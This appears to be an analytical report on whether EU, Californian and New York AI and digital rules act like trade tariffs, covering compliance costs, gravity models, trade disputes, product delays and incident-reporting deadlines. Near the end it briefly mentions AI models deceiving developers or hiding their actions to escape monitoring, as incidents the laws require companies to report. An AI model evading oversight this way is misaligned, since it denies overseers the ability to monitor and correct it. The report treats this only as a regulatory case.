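The best-known comparison comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. In *EU Regulatory Actions Against US Tech Companies Are a De Facto Tariff*, Aka (2025) uses three indicators to argue that four EU laws work like tariffs on American companies: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on privacy, the Digital Markets Act on competition, the Digital Services Act on online content, and the AI Act.

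The first is that the laws "disproportionately target" American companies. The Digital Markets Act puts special duties on very large platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Five of the first six were American (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft) and the sixth was the Chinese company ByteDance. The Commission later added the Dutch company Booking.com. American companies also received nine of the ten largest GDPR fines.

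The second indicator compares fines with tariff revenue. According to Aka, fines on large American technology companies came to $2.03 billion in 2023, about 6 per cent of the EU's $34.2 billion of tariff revenue, and almost $6.7 billion in 2024. She divides the 2024 fines by the 2023 tariff revenue, because the 2024 revenue figure was not yet available, and gets 19.5 per cent.

Her third indicator is that the laws protect European rivals. They impose compliance costs that fall mostly on the largest platforms, make those platforms share data, and ban practices such as ranking their own services first. Aka also cites European cloud schemes that require customers' data to stay in a particular place, a rule American providers find hard to meet.

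Aka's 19.5 per cent is not a tariff rate. Dividing the fines by the companies' European sales would have come closer to one, and if those sales were $300 billion, the result would be about 2 per cent. An importer also owes a tariff on every sale, whereas a company can avoid a fine by obeying the law, although obeying has its own cost.

None of the money came from the AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025. Aka includes the Act among the laws with heavy compliance costs but gives no figure for it.

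One of her arguments even implies a low tariff equivalent. She writes that the big American companies have invested too much in Europe to leave, which makes the laws "less of a barrier and more of an extractive levy". If a company pays a fine out of its profits, keeps its prices the same and loses no customers, both the price-gap method and a gravity model would give a tariff equivalent of zero, even if the fine were unfair.

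EU officials reply that the laws apply to every company that meets the criteria, wherever it is based. Aka answers that legislators can choose criteria that catch mostly foreign companies. She cites a report that Andreas Schwab, who steered the Digital Markets Act through the European Parliament, suggested concentrating on the "top five" platforms. She also cites a 1988 case in which the European Court of Justice ruled against Denmark's requirement that drinks be sold only in approved reusable containers. The rule applied to all brewers but was much harder for foreign ones to meet.

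That answer is stronger for the Digital Markets Act than for the AI Act. The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a system does, so a small Danish company that sells software for sorting job applications has the same duties as Microsoft would. Its rules for general-purpose models also bind Mistral, a French developer. Since fixed costs weigh more on small companies, the AI Act could put European start-ups at a disadvantage against large American companies. California's SB 53, with its $500 million revenue threshold, also falls mainly on American companies, because most of the largest AI developers are American.

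The European Commission also disputes the purpose that Aka attributes to the laws. It says they protect consumers and ensure fair competition, Euronews reported in April 2026. Aka responds that a law with a legitimate aim can still protect domestic companies. That is true, as the Swedish headlight wipers showed, but it applies to almost any safety rule and doesn't help measure one.

Some outside economists accept part of the analogy. Zhao Yongsheng, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that the EU had dealt with American technology companies through fines in place of tariffs. The article, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026), also reports that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the EU's fines on Google alone exceeded 2 per cent of the EU budget. Like Aka's 19.5 per cent, this comparison shows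 how much the fines matter to the government that collects them, but not how much they raise prices or reduce trade.

### Compliance budgets

The most quoted figure for the AI Act itself is €31 billion over five years. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, published it in 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. The estimate drew on a study the Commission had ordered for its own impact assessment. The researchers, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, had estimated that a supplier of a high-risk system costing €170,000 to develop might spend about €29,000 on compliance, or 17 per cent of the development cost.

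At 17 per cent, €31 billion in compliance costs implies about €180 billion of spending on AI. Some of the CEPS researchers objected that the 17 per cent covered only high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications. If 10 per cent of the €180 billion went to high-risk systems, compliance would cost about €3 billion. They also said that the 17 per cent applied only to a supplier that did none of the required work already. A company that tests its software and keeps records anyway would spend less. In its proposal, the Commission put the supplier's cost for the same €170,000 system at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that it complied. Together, these come to 5 to 9 per cent of the €170,000.

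Legislators have also since postponed the high-risk rules, which account for the cost and were due to apply well within the five years.

Even a correct total of compliance costs across the EU economy would not be a tariff equivalent. Suppose a supplier develops a system for €170,000, spends €29,000 on compliance once, and sells the system to 100 customers for €5,000 a year each. Over five years it earns €2.5 million, so compliance adds 17 per cent to the development cost but comes to a little over 1 per cent of sales. With only two customers, it would earn €50,000, and compliance would equal 58 per cent of sales. The effect on price depends on how many customers share the cost. The effect on trade depends on whether foreign suppliers pay more than European ones, which the total does not show.

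The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, told the US Trade Representative that the AI Act, the Digital Markets Act, the GDPR and several other EU measures each cost, or will probably cost, major American technology companies more than $100 million a year in direct compliance. It expects the indirect costs, such as delayed products and reduced investment, to be much larger.

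To recover $100 million, a company with $20 billion of yearly sales in the EU would need to raise its prices by 0.5 per cent, and a company with $1 billion by 10 per cent. The price effect of ICLE's figure therefore depends heavily on a company's sales, and the figure doesn't separate out the spending that makes a system safer. Some widely quoted numbers also relate to other laws. Meta's 590,000 engineering hours, for example, were spent on the Digital Markets Act rather than the AI Act.

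### Clauses about AI in trade agreements

Sisto and van der Marel did use a gravity model. In Sisto and van der Marel (2025), in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, a paper from the European Centre for International Political Economy, they asked whether countries trade more when their trade agreements contain clauses that matter to AI. (PTAs are preferential trade agreements, whose members give each other better terms than they give outsiders.)

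Sisto and van der Marel started from a database of digital clauses in more than 430 agreements and picked out 22 types relevant to AI, in five groups: customs duties on digital products, data protection, rules on moving data, newer topics such as technical standards and data sharing, and intellectual property. They found 537 such clauses in 137 agreements. About 60 per cent were binding, meaning that one government can take another to dispute settlement for breaking them. The rest contained softer promises, such as to "promote" or "work towards" something. For each pair of countries in each year, they then calculated a depth score from 0 to 1, based on how many of these clauses were in force between the two countries.

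To identify which trade depends on AI, they used a 2021 survey of European companies and kept the industries in which the share of companies using at least one kind of AI was at or above the median. That share was 28 per cent in information technology and 20 per cent in telecommunications, but the list also includes chemicals, cars and other transport equipment, property, and wood and paper products, where it was 7 to 12 per cent.

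The model covers trade from 2000 to 2020 and uses Poisson estimation. It includes the usual fixed effects for exporters, importers and country pairs, and a steady trend for each pair to remove any growth already under way before the two countries signed. The deepest binding clauses were associated with about 13.2 per cent more trade in the chosen industries, and the deepest non-binding ones with 11.8 per cent more. Both results are significant only at the 10 per cent level, so chance alone could produce results this strong about one time in ten or slightly less.

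These percentages are for an agreement at the top of the scale. Based on the same coefficients, binding clauses of half that depth would be associated with only about 5 per cent more trade. Sisto and van der Marel don't convert their results to a tariff equivalent. A 13.2 per cent increase in trade is equivalent to removing a tariff of 2.5 per cent if the trade elasticity is 5, or 4.2 per cent if it is 3.

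In separate estimates for the five groups, binding clauses had a significant effect only for customs duties and data protection, while non-binding clauses had one for moving data and for the newer topics. The clauses on duties, which are mostly promises not to charge customs duties on downloads and other electronic deliveries, were on their own associated with about 13 per cent more trade. But from 1998 until March 2026, all members of the World Trade Organization had agreed not to charge such duties, so during the years in the study the clauses confirmed an existing exemption. The clauses may have reassured companies that the exemption would last, or governments that sign them may also do other things that increase digital trade.

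This design doesn't measure the effect of any safety law. The trade data end in 2020, before the EU, California or New York had passed any of the laws in the first section. The model also estimates the effect of promises between governments, whereas those laws apply to every supplier whether or not its government has signed anything. The clauses closest to a safety law cover common standards and mutual recognition for digital technologies. Sisto and van der Marel group them with competition policy and data sharing, and in that group only the non-binding clauses had a significant effect. Governments might reasonably conclude that informal cooperation on standards is worth trying, but not that an AI law acts like a tariff of a given size.

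### A tax that already has a rate

If an AI rule converted neatly into a tariff, policymakers would have something like a digital services tax. This is a tax on the revenue a large company earns from users in the taxing country through certain online activities, such as advertising. *The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* (Mitikj and Stojkoski, 2026) describes the British and French versions. The United Kingdom charges 2 per cent on revenue above an allowance of £25 million. France charges 3 per cent on all the covered revenue of a company that exceeds its thresholds.

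Suppose a company earns 100 million from covered services in each country, in local currency. It owes £1.5 million (1.5 per cent) in the United Kingdom and €3 million (3 per cent) in France. To have as much left after the French tax as before, it would have to raise its prices by 3.1 per cent, because it keeps only 97 of every 100 it charges. This calculation doesn't require a price gap or an elasticity. The comparison with a tariff is imperfect, since domestic companies can owe the tax too. Companies may also absorb part of it. Muddasani and Langenmayr (2025), cited by Mitikj and Stojkoski, found that Amazon raised its fees to sellers by about half the rate of the tax, and that the sellers passed most of the increase on to consumers.

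The rate of a digital services tax is known, but its effect on trade is much harder to find. Mitikj and Stojkoski used estimates, based on company revenues for 2016 to 2024, of trade between 189 countries in 31 categories of digital product, such as games, advertising and booking commissions. In their gravity model, each extra percentage point of tax was associated with about 16 per cent less trade, whereas a trade elasticity of 5 would predict a fall of only about 5 per cent. The association almost disappeared when they added fixed effects for each importing country, or each pair of countries, so the tax was probably not the main reason that countries with one imported fewer digital products than others.

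They also ran an event study, which follows trade through the years around a change in policy. Trade fell by 8 to 10 per cent soon after a country introduced the tax, but had recovered two years later. For a 3 per cent tax, a 9 per cent fall implies an elasticity of about 3, which is more believable than 16. But a researcher would find a substantial barrier with data for only the first year and none with data for only the third.

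Mitikj and Stojkoski use "tariff equivalent" differently from the rest of the literature, to mean the customs duty on the nearest physical product, such as a boxed copy of a video game, applied to the download. Governments have been free to charge such duties since the WTO agreement on electronic deliveries lapsed at the end of March 2026, but none has done so yet. In a simulation for 2024, adding them to existing digital services taxes raises revenue from $2.7 billion to $6.9 billion and reduces trade by 1.4 per cent. If the simulation instead uses the larger trade effect estimated by comparing countries, trade falls by 7.6 per cent and revenue is only $4.0 billion. The simulations assume that trade responds to a duty as it would to a digital services tax of the same size.

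Data on digital services taxes also complicate the idea that they are a tax on America. A French customer who buys from an American company's Irish subsidiary counts as importing from Ireland, unless researchers reassign the sale to the parent company's country. Without that reassignment, most digital services tax payments come from places such as Ireland and Luxembourg. An economist estimating the effect of the AI Act on American companies would also have to decide whether to reassign sales, and the estimate might depend on that choice.

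### AI rules in American trade disputes

The US government has treated foreign AI rules as trade barriers without putting a percentage on them. Every year the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) sends the president and Congress a list of what it considers significant foreign barriers to American exports. The latest list (USTR 2026) came out on 31 March.

St. Louis (2026) reports in *Trump’s Updated “Special Book* that the list again includes the EU AI Act and adds AI policies in five other jurisdictions. St. Louis works for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes much of the list, and she objects that officials label these policies barriers because large technology companies dislike them. Her examples of the new entries include Japanese subsidies for domestic AI infrastructure and government purchasing rules in South Korea and Ecuador. These are meant at least partly to build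 up local industry, so they are closer to protectionism than to a requirement to assess a model's risks. The list puts them all under the same heading, and the number of entries doesn't show how much trade any of them prevents.

Most of the American threats have concerned other digital laws. In September 2025, President Trump threatened a trade investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 after the EU fined Google $3.5 billion for favouring its own advertising services (The Washington Times, 2025). Section 301 lets the president impose tariffs on countries whose trade practices are found to be "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". These criteria do not require an estimate of a tariff equivalent.

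Two months later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, offered the EU "a cool steel and aluminum" deal if it rolled back its technology rules. The United States was then charging 50 per cent tariffs on European steel and aluminium. Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025) reports that Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that the rules were "not up for negotiation". The offer puts a price of a sort on the technology rules, but that price reflects the steel tariff. Lutnick could have made the same offer even if the rules had cost American companies nothing, and however much good they did.

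Even so, the Commission was already loosening some of its rules. The week before Lutnick's visit, it had proposed simplifying its data protection law and the AI Act, which the Italian news site Eunews (2025) saw as a nod to American multinationals. That proposal led to the postponement of the high-risk rules. The delay would have been reasonable even without American pressure, because the technical standards were late.

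In December 2025, USTR threatened fees on European service companies that operate in the United States, such as Spotify and DHL, if the EU continued what USTR called discriminatory lawsuits, taxes and fines (Fortune, 2025). The day before, Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, had defended its rules as "democratically adopted" (Bloomberg, *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules*, 2025). By April 2026 he was offering a "digital dialogue" but no changes to legislation. In June, one day after the EU ratified its trade deal with the United States, Trump threatened 100 per cent tariffs on any country with a digital services tax, which in France was 3 per cent (Stan, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, 2026).

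On 23 July 2026 the EU fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act for favouring its own services in search results and in its app store. The next day Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted "a substantial TARIFF", according to the Associated Press article *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026). ITIF (2026) welcomed the announcement, having published a detailed case for such an investigation in June. That case concerned the Digital Markets Act, not the AI Act. According to the market research firm TrendForce (2026), USTR had not formally opened an investigation as of 27 July. USTR would normally have to publish a notice, ask for comments and define which practices it was examining. Any tariffs could then fall on goods unrelated to the dispute, such as French wine.

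In October the United States again refused to lower tariffs on steel and other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a POLITICO report shared by the digital rights campaigner Penfrat (2026). By late November the dispute had moved to industry, with a new American tariff initiative over alleged excess capacity in European factories. *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (Gaveas 2026), published in the Greek edition of HuffPost, reports that the Commission rejected the allegation and demanded that the United States keep to the agreed 15 per cent ceiling on tariffs on European goods. The EU can suspend its own tariff cuts if the United States breaks the agreement.

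## What would an estimate for AI rules have to overcome?

To estimate a tariff equivalent for an AI law, an economist would need either a price gap or a shortfall in trade. Both are hard to observe, partly because of how companies sell AI and partly because there are few laws to study.

### Free, bundled and worldwide prices

Apple's new assistant, Siri AI, comes free with the software on its devices, according to PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026). The price-gap formula divides the domestic price by the world price, so it is undefined when both are zero. Apple has to recover the cost of complying with any rule through something else it sells, such as the phone.

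Phone prices can mislead too, because Apple has not released Siri AI on iPhones in the EU. Suppose a phone costs 800 before tax in both Paris and New York. The price gap is zero, but only the New York buyer gets the assistant. If buyers value the assistant at 40, the Paris buyer is in effect paying about 5 per cent more for the same phone. Hedonic pricing could estimate the assistant's value only if shops in one market sold the phone both with and without it.

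Many AI services have a price, but it may be the same in every country. Suppose a developer has 500,000 subscribers who pay 20 a month, 100,000 of them in the EU, and an EU rule costs it 12 million a year. If nobody cancels, the developer can recover the money by charging everyone 22 a month or by raising the price to 30 for EU subscribers only. The tariff equivalent is zero in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

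Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, published when the Act was still a draft, describes a similar choice for companies that sell software for managing employees. A vendor might comply everywhere, so that multinational clients can use the software freely in the EU, or charge more for use there. If it complies everywhere, better price data would not reveal the cost of compliance. An economist could instead compare prices before and after the law, but would have to allow for new models, cheaper computing and everything else that changes the price of AI.

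Some products have no European price to compare. In October 2026, Apple said it would not sell its HomeView smart-home hub in the EU because Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones there, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026). The hub costs $299 in the United States, but without an EU price, the price-gap method cannot measure the barrier that keeps it out entirely.

### Sales that trade statistics miss

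Trade statistics sort services by type, such as finance or computer services, not by whether AI performs them. The World Trade Organization faced this problem in *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), which simulates how AI might change trade up to 2040. In its most optimistic scenario, AI raises trade in "digitally delivered services" by nearly 18 percentage points compared with the baseline. That category can include teaching, healthcare and finance, so the figure measures AI's effect on trade in general, not how much AI countries trade. If AI services made up 5 per cent of such a category and a law cut them by a fifth, the total would fall by only 1 per cent, which an economist could easily mistake for noise.

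Sisto and van der Marel worked around the lack of data by choosing industries in which many companies use AI, so their sample includes wood and paper products. That approach can't isolate the effect of a law on AI developers, because a paper mill that uses AI to plan its deliveries exports paper rather than AI.

Sales through subsidiaries distort the figures for AI as they do for other digital services. If an American developer serves Europe through a company in Dublin, US-EU trade figures would include only what the Dublin company pays its parent, which may depend more on tax planning than on the number of subscribers. HomeView would not be counted as a service, so any lost EU sales would appear in customs records as fewer imports from whichever country assembles it.

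Better data could solve most of this. If AI developers reported their revenue by customer location, economists could estimate trade in subscriptions and model access, as Mitikj and Stojkoski do for other digital products. Free services would still be missing because they have no sales value, but economists could count their users instead.

### Few exporters and few laws

Even perfect trade data might not contain the comparison a gravity model needs. The importer effect absorbs the effect of any rule that applies equally to all foreign suppliers. Few countries export frontier models, so there are also few suppliers to compare. If the United States were the only exporter, the importer effect could account for all of the EU's imports, regardless of how the law had affected them.

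Adding domestic sales, as Benz and Jaax did, would show only whether the law hurt foreign suppliers more than European ones. An economist who instead removed the importer effect would attribute any fall in imports to the law, even if something else that happened in the EU that year caused it.

An estimate would have to separate the effects of several events in 2026. On 2 August the EU began enforcing the AI Act and applying its transparency rules, including a duty to mark AI-generated content, as the law firm Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* explains. Yearly trade data cannot separate the effects of two changes that began on the same day. Two months earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos models offline worldwide, citing a claimed way around their safeguards, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Anthropic restored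 them on 1 July. A comparison of European sales in the first and second halves of the year would have to account for this interruption, although no European rule was involved.

An estimate for California or New York would be harder still, because economists have no data on trade in services between American states. Many of the developers that California regulates are also based there, so the law is a domestic rule for them.

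More detailed statistics won't create variation, but it may emerge over time. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American state bills with foreign approaches up to June 2026, finds that jurisdictions disagree about key definitions and whom their rules should cover. As more of these laws take effect on different dates, economists will have more cases to compare, though the differences that would help them also make compliance expensive.

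### A fixed cost has no single percentage

Much of the cost of a testing rule doesn't grow with a company's sales, as the cost of a tariff does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes automated tests that each covered model undergoes before release, followed where necessary by expert attempts to break its safeguards and by outside evaluations that OpenAI calls "resource-intensive". The cost of this testing depends on how many models a developer releases. Other costs, such as monitoring for misuse and investigating incidents, probably grow with use.

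Suppose a rule costs every company $10 million a year.

| Company's yearly sales | Cost as a share of sales |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% |
| $500 million | 2% |
| $50 million | 20% |

If a market contains one company with $10 billion of sales and ten with $50 million each, and each spends $10 million on compliance, the cost is 0.1 per cent of sales for the large company and 20 per cent for each small one. Their combined spending is about 1 per cent of their combined sales, which is far too high for the large company and far too low for the small ones. The simple average of the eleven percentages is about 18, which is roughly right for the small companies but even further off for the large one.

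The 20 per cent doesn't predict the small company's price either. Suppose it has 1 million customers, who each pay $50 a year and cost $25 to serve. It earns $25 million before compliance costs and $15 million after them. If it raises its price by 20 per cent to recover the $10 million, and the demand elasticity is 2, it loses 40 per cent of its customers. It then earns $35 from each of the remaining 600,000, which is $21 million before compliance costs and $11 million after. The company makes more by keeping the old price and absorbing the compliance costs, so the price gap is zero. A real 20 per cent tariff would raise the cost of each sale and give the company a reason to charge more.

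A company with only 300,000 such customers earns $7.5 million from them, less than the rule costs, so it leaves the market. The first company's customers see no change under the same rule. If enough companies leave, the survivors face less competition and may raise their prices later.

The loss of the small companies would barely show in trade figures. If all ten left and none of their customers switched to the large company, total sales would fall by about 5 per cent, which is equivalent to a 1 per cent tariff at a trade elasticity of 5. If all the customers switched, sales would not fall and the tariff equivalent would be zero.

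California and New York reduce the problem by applying their most demanding duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million, for which a $10 million compliance cost is at most 2 per cent of worldwide revenue. But a developer that earns $500 million worldwide and $20 million in New York would spend half of its New York sales on compliance if it did the work only for that state. Whether it would do the work only for New York depends on its other markets and on how much testing it would have done anyway. OpenAI had its own Preparedness Framework for severe risks before it wrote the document for regulators.

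Company accounts would show what each developer spends, which would be much better than the €31 billion estimate. No single percentage applies to all companies, so a more useful estimate would give the cost for companies of different sizes and the level of sales below which a company leaves the market.

### When one jurisdiction's rule applies everywhere

Companies sometimes follow a strict rule in every market because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect because companies often follow EU rules outside the EU. Websites around the world ask visitors to accept cookies partly for this reason.

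Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the draft AI Act would have the same effect, and tentatively concluded that parts of it would. They argue that a company is more likely to sell its EU version elsewhere if:

- the EU market is too large to abandon;
- EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules;
- regulators are capable enough to write workable rules and enforce them;
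- customers will not leave over a slightly higher price or lower quality;
- a second version would be expensive.

The last condition depends on how early in development the versions must diverge. A developer that must change a basic feature may have to maintain two sets of technology. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a strong effect for medical devices and some software for managing workers, and a weaker one for credit scoring, where markets are more regional.

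Brookings expected the Act to have less effect outside Europe. A factory saves money by building every lift to the same design, but programmers can vary code cheaply. LinkedIn's recommendations draw on a worldwide network of users, so LinkedIn would find it hard to comply with the Act only for Europeans. But a company that builds separate hiring systems for each client could easily follow the Act in Europe alone. It might keep performance logs everywhere, since the code is already written, but pay for human oversight only where the law requires it.

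For large models, the case for a worldwide effect has become stronger since then. Slaughter and May say that running a different model for each region often takes too much computing power. They cite Anthropic as a developer that has already made worldwide changes to comply with EU rules, apparently referring to its new text watermark, which slightly alters the model's choice of words. Documents are even easier to share across regions. OpenAI wrote one framework, with a single set of risk categories, to satisfy both California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *EU AI Act* guidance for customers says the company also publishes summaries of its training data because the AI Act requires them. Anyone in the world can read these summaries.

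The survey evidence for a wider effect is weaker than it sounds. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47 per cent of the companies that cite the Act in public disclosures are headquartered outside the EU. That is about 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample. Of the 2,973 companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation's data, 13 per cent have a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 per cent of those mention the Act. Hajdari first describes the 96 as having no legal obligation to follow the Act, but later notes that it binds foreign companies whose systems are used in the EU, so some of them may be obeying a law that applies to them. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies have changed only the services they offer to Europeans.

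Any Brussels effect would lower the estimated cost of the law. Suppose the Act adds 2 per cent to a developer's costs and the developer follows it everywhere, including at home. Anderson and van Wincoop's equation depends on the cost of selling to one country relative to the others. These costs have all risen equally, so the estimated tariff equivalent is zero. If half of the 2 per cent applies only to European sales, the estimate is about 1 per cent. In Brookings' example, the estimate would include the cost of human oversight but not the cost of the logs.

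The comparison would miss the benefits too. If Japanese customers get the same safer model as Europeans, a researcher who compares AI accidents in Japan and the EU will find no difference, however many the Act has prevented. Better trade data can't solve this, because the rule has affected every market. Developers could help by stating which of their changes apply worldwide and which apply only in one region.

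### Products that arrive late or not at all

Markeviciute (2026) writes in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that technology companies increasingly blame EU rules when they hold products back. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how often companies hold back large language models, and why. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026.

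In the EU, 11 per cent of the models arrived later than in the United States or not at all, compared with 7 per cent in the UK. Meta held back the most, about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU. Of the 68 delays and non-releases in the two markets, the GovAI researchers tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing languages. The main legal obstacle was data protection, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Figueiredo (2026) reported the findings under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, although its rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of their data and were not yet enforceable.

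The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. The researchers think EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. A count of rules or a measure of regulatory distance would miss this difference.

Other cases from 2025 and 2026 involve products built on models. The table draws on TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*, Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026), Fortune (2025) and Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026).

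| Product | What happened in the EU | What the company or reporter blamed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 4 models | Not released at launch in April 2025 | EU regulation in general | TechRepublic |
| Meta's chatbots in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Arrived 18 months after the US | EU regulation in general | TechRepublic |
| First Apple Intelligence features | Arrived in April 2025, after an October 2024 launch in the US | Digital Markets Act | Stan |
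| Live translation for AirPods | Delayed in 2025 | Digital Markets Act | Fortune |
| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Announced in June 2026 with no EU date | Digital Markets Act | Apple |

Siri AI's delay in the European Union shows how hard it can be to attribute a delay to a law. Apple says that the Digital Markets Act, as regulators interpret it, would make it give rival assistants direct access to users' data and control over their apps. It offered to introduce a safer form of access over 18 months, and the European Commission refused. A Commission spokesman replied that "absolutely nothing" in the Act stops Apple from launching products and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). On both accounts, Apple would not launch on the terms the Commission required.

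They also leave little doubt that the dispute is about competition law. Apple is offering Siri AI to Europeans on Macs. The AI Act and the data protection law apply to Macs as well as phones, so neither can easily explain why only phone and tablet users go without it. Apple's complaint is that the competition rule would make its users less safe. An economist who counted the missing sales as a cost of AI safety regulation would have attributed them to the wrong law.

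Economists could convert some delays into a tariff equivalent. The web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then ranked the most capable model, reached the EU 71 days after the United States. If a model's sales are spread evenly over a year, a 71-day delay loses about 19 per cent of them, which is equivalent to a tariff of about 4 per cent with an elasticity of 5. But developers in the EU could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day, and other customers may have waited or chosen a rival. The same calculation would also give an infinite tariff for a year-long delay, even if nobody wanted the model.

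Release dates are still better evidence than trade figures for this purpose, because they are public, exact to the day and comparable between markets. GovAI's data end in May 2026, when the EU had not yet begun enforcing the AI Act. In the first five months of that year, the researchers found no publicly released model that reached the EU or the UK late. A rise in late releases after 2 August would be the first sign that the Act itself was keeping models out, provided the researchers could rule out other causes.

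## How else can friction be separated from safety in AI rules?

Release dates can reveal that a law keeps products out of a market, but not whether it prevents harm there. A regulator who wants to know both can set the trade data aside and examine the law one requirement at a time, asking four things about each:

- What does it cost a company that is subject to no other rule on the matter?
- What extra does it cost a company that already meets another jurisdiction's rule?
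- What harm does it prevent?
- Does it treat foreign companies worse than domestic ones?

When a company faces no other rule, its cost of complying with a rule reflects how strict that rule is. When a company already meets another rule, only the extra cost of complying comes from regulatory divergence. That extra cost may not all be friction, because the extra work could prevent more harm.

One example is New York's RAISE Act as it applies to a large developer that already complies with California's SB 53. The dollar figures in this table are illustrative.

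| New York requirement | Yearly cost with no other rule | Extra yearly cost after complying in California | What the extra could buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | $2,000,000 | $0 | Nothing, since one document serves both states |
| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | $610,000 | $210,000 | Earlier warning ($200,000) and a second copy of the report ($10,000) |
| File a disclosure statement and help fund the scheme | $100,000 | $100,000 | A list of developers and staff to read their reports |
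| Total | $2,710,000 | $310,000 | |

Adding up all compliance costs would put the burden at $2.71 million. Divergence accounts for $310,000 of that, and the one item that almost certainly doesn't improve safety accounts for $10,000.

The zero for the framework is realistic. According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the two states require identical frameworks and reports on new models. The wording differs slightly, since New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles risks, but a detailed document satisfies California too. The disclosure statement is harder to judge. Disclosing information such as the company's addresses and main owners prevents no harm by itself, but the fee pays for the office that enforces the rest of the law.

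The extra cost also depends on which rule a company complied with first. A developer that already reports to New York within 72 hours would pay only $10,000 more to report to California. Regulatory distance is the same in both directions, so it doesn't account for this order.

On paper, neither state treats outsiders worse. Both impose the same reporting duty on a Californian, a Texan and a French developer.

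### Reporting one incident to several governments

Incident reporting is a good test of the method because several jurisdictions require it in different ways. For the American laws, the table draws on the California text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers the most advanced general-purpose models.

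| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 5 days |
| A death | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health or property | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
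| First report contains | Four items | The same four | The same four | Seven items |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

The state deadlines apply only to incidents that meet the state's definition, which is the same in California and New York. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Under the EU code, serious harm to one person's health is enough to qualify.

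The AI Act only requires these developers to report "without undue delay", according to the copy of Article 55 in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have fixed deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*. They must report to the authorities of each member state where the incident occurred.

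As with car regulation, neither the EU nor the US is stricter in every respect. The EU code gives developers less time than New York does to report an infrastructure failure, but more time to report a death.

Faster incident reporting could improve safety. The California and New York legislatures both justified their laws by the need for timely reports, but they chose deadlines 12 days apart. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reporting partly as an early warning system. If a model has learned to hide its actions from its developer, 12 more days of warning might let officials ask other developers to check their own models. But a developer must already report imminent danger to life within 24 hours in all three states, so New York's shorter deadline helps only with less urgent incidents.

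When the deadline starts running also matters. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's 72 hours can start once it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred. If engineers have good grounds to suspect an incident on a Monday and confirm it on Friday, the New York report is due by Thursday, while the California report may not be due until 19 days after that Monday. A very early report may contain mistakes, so both states let developers amend it, and the EU accepts an incomplete first report.

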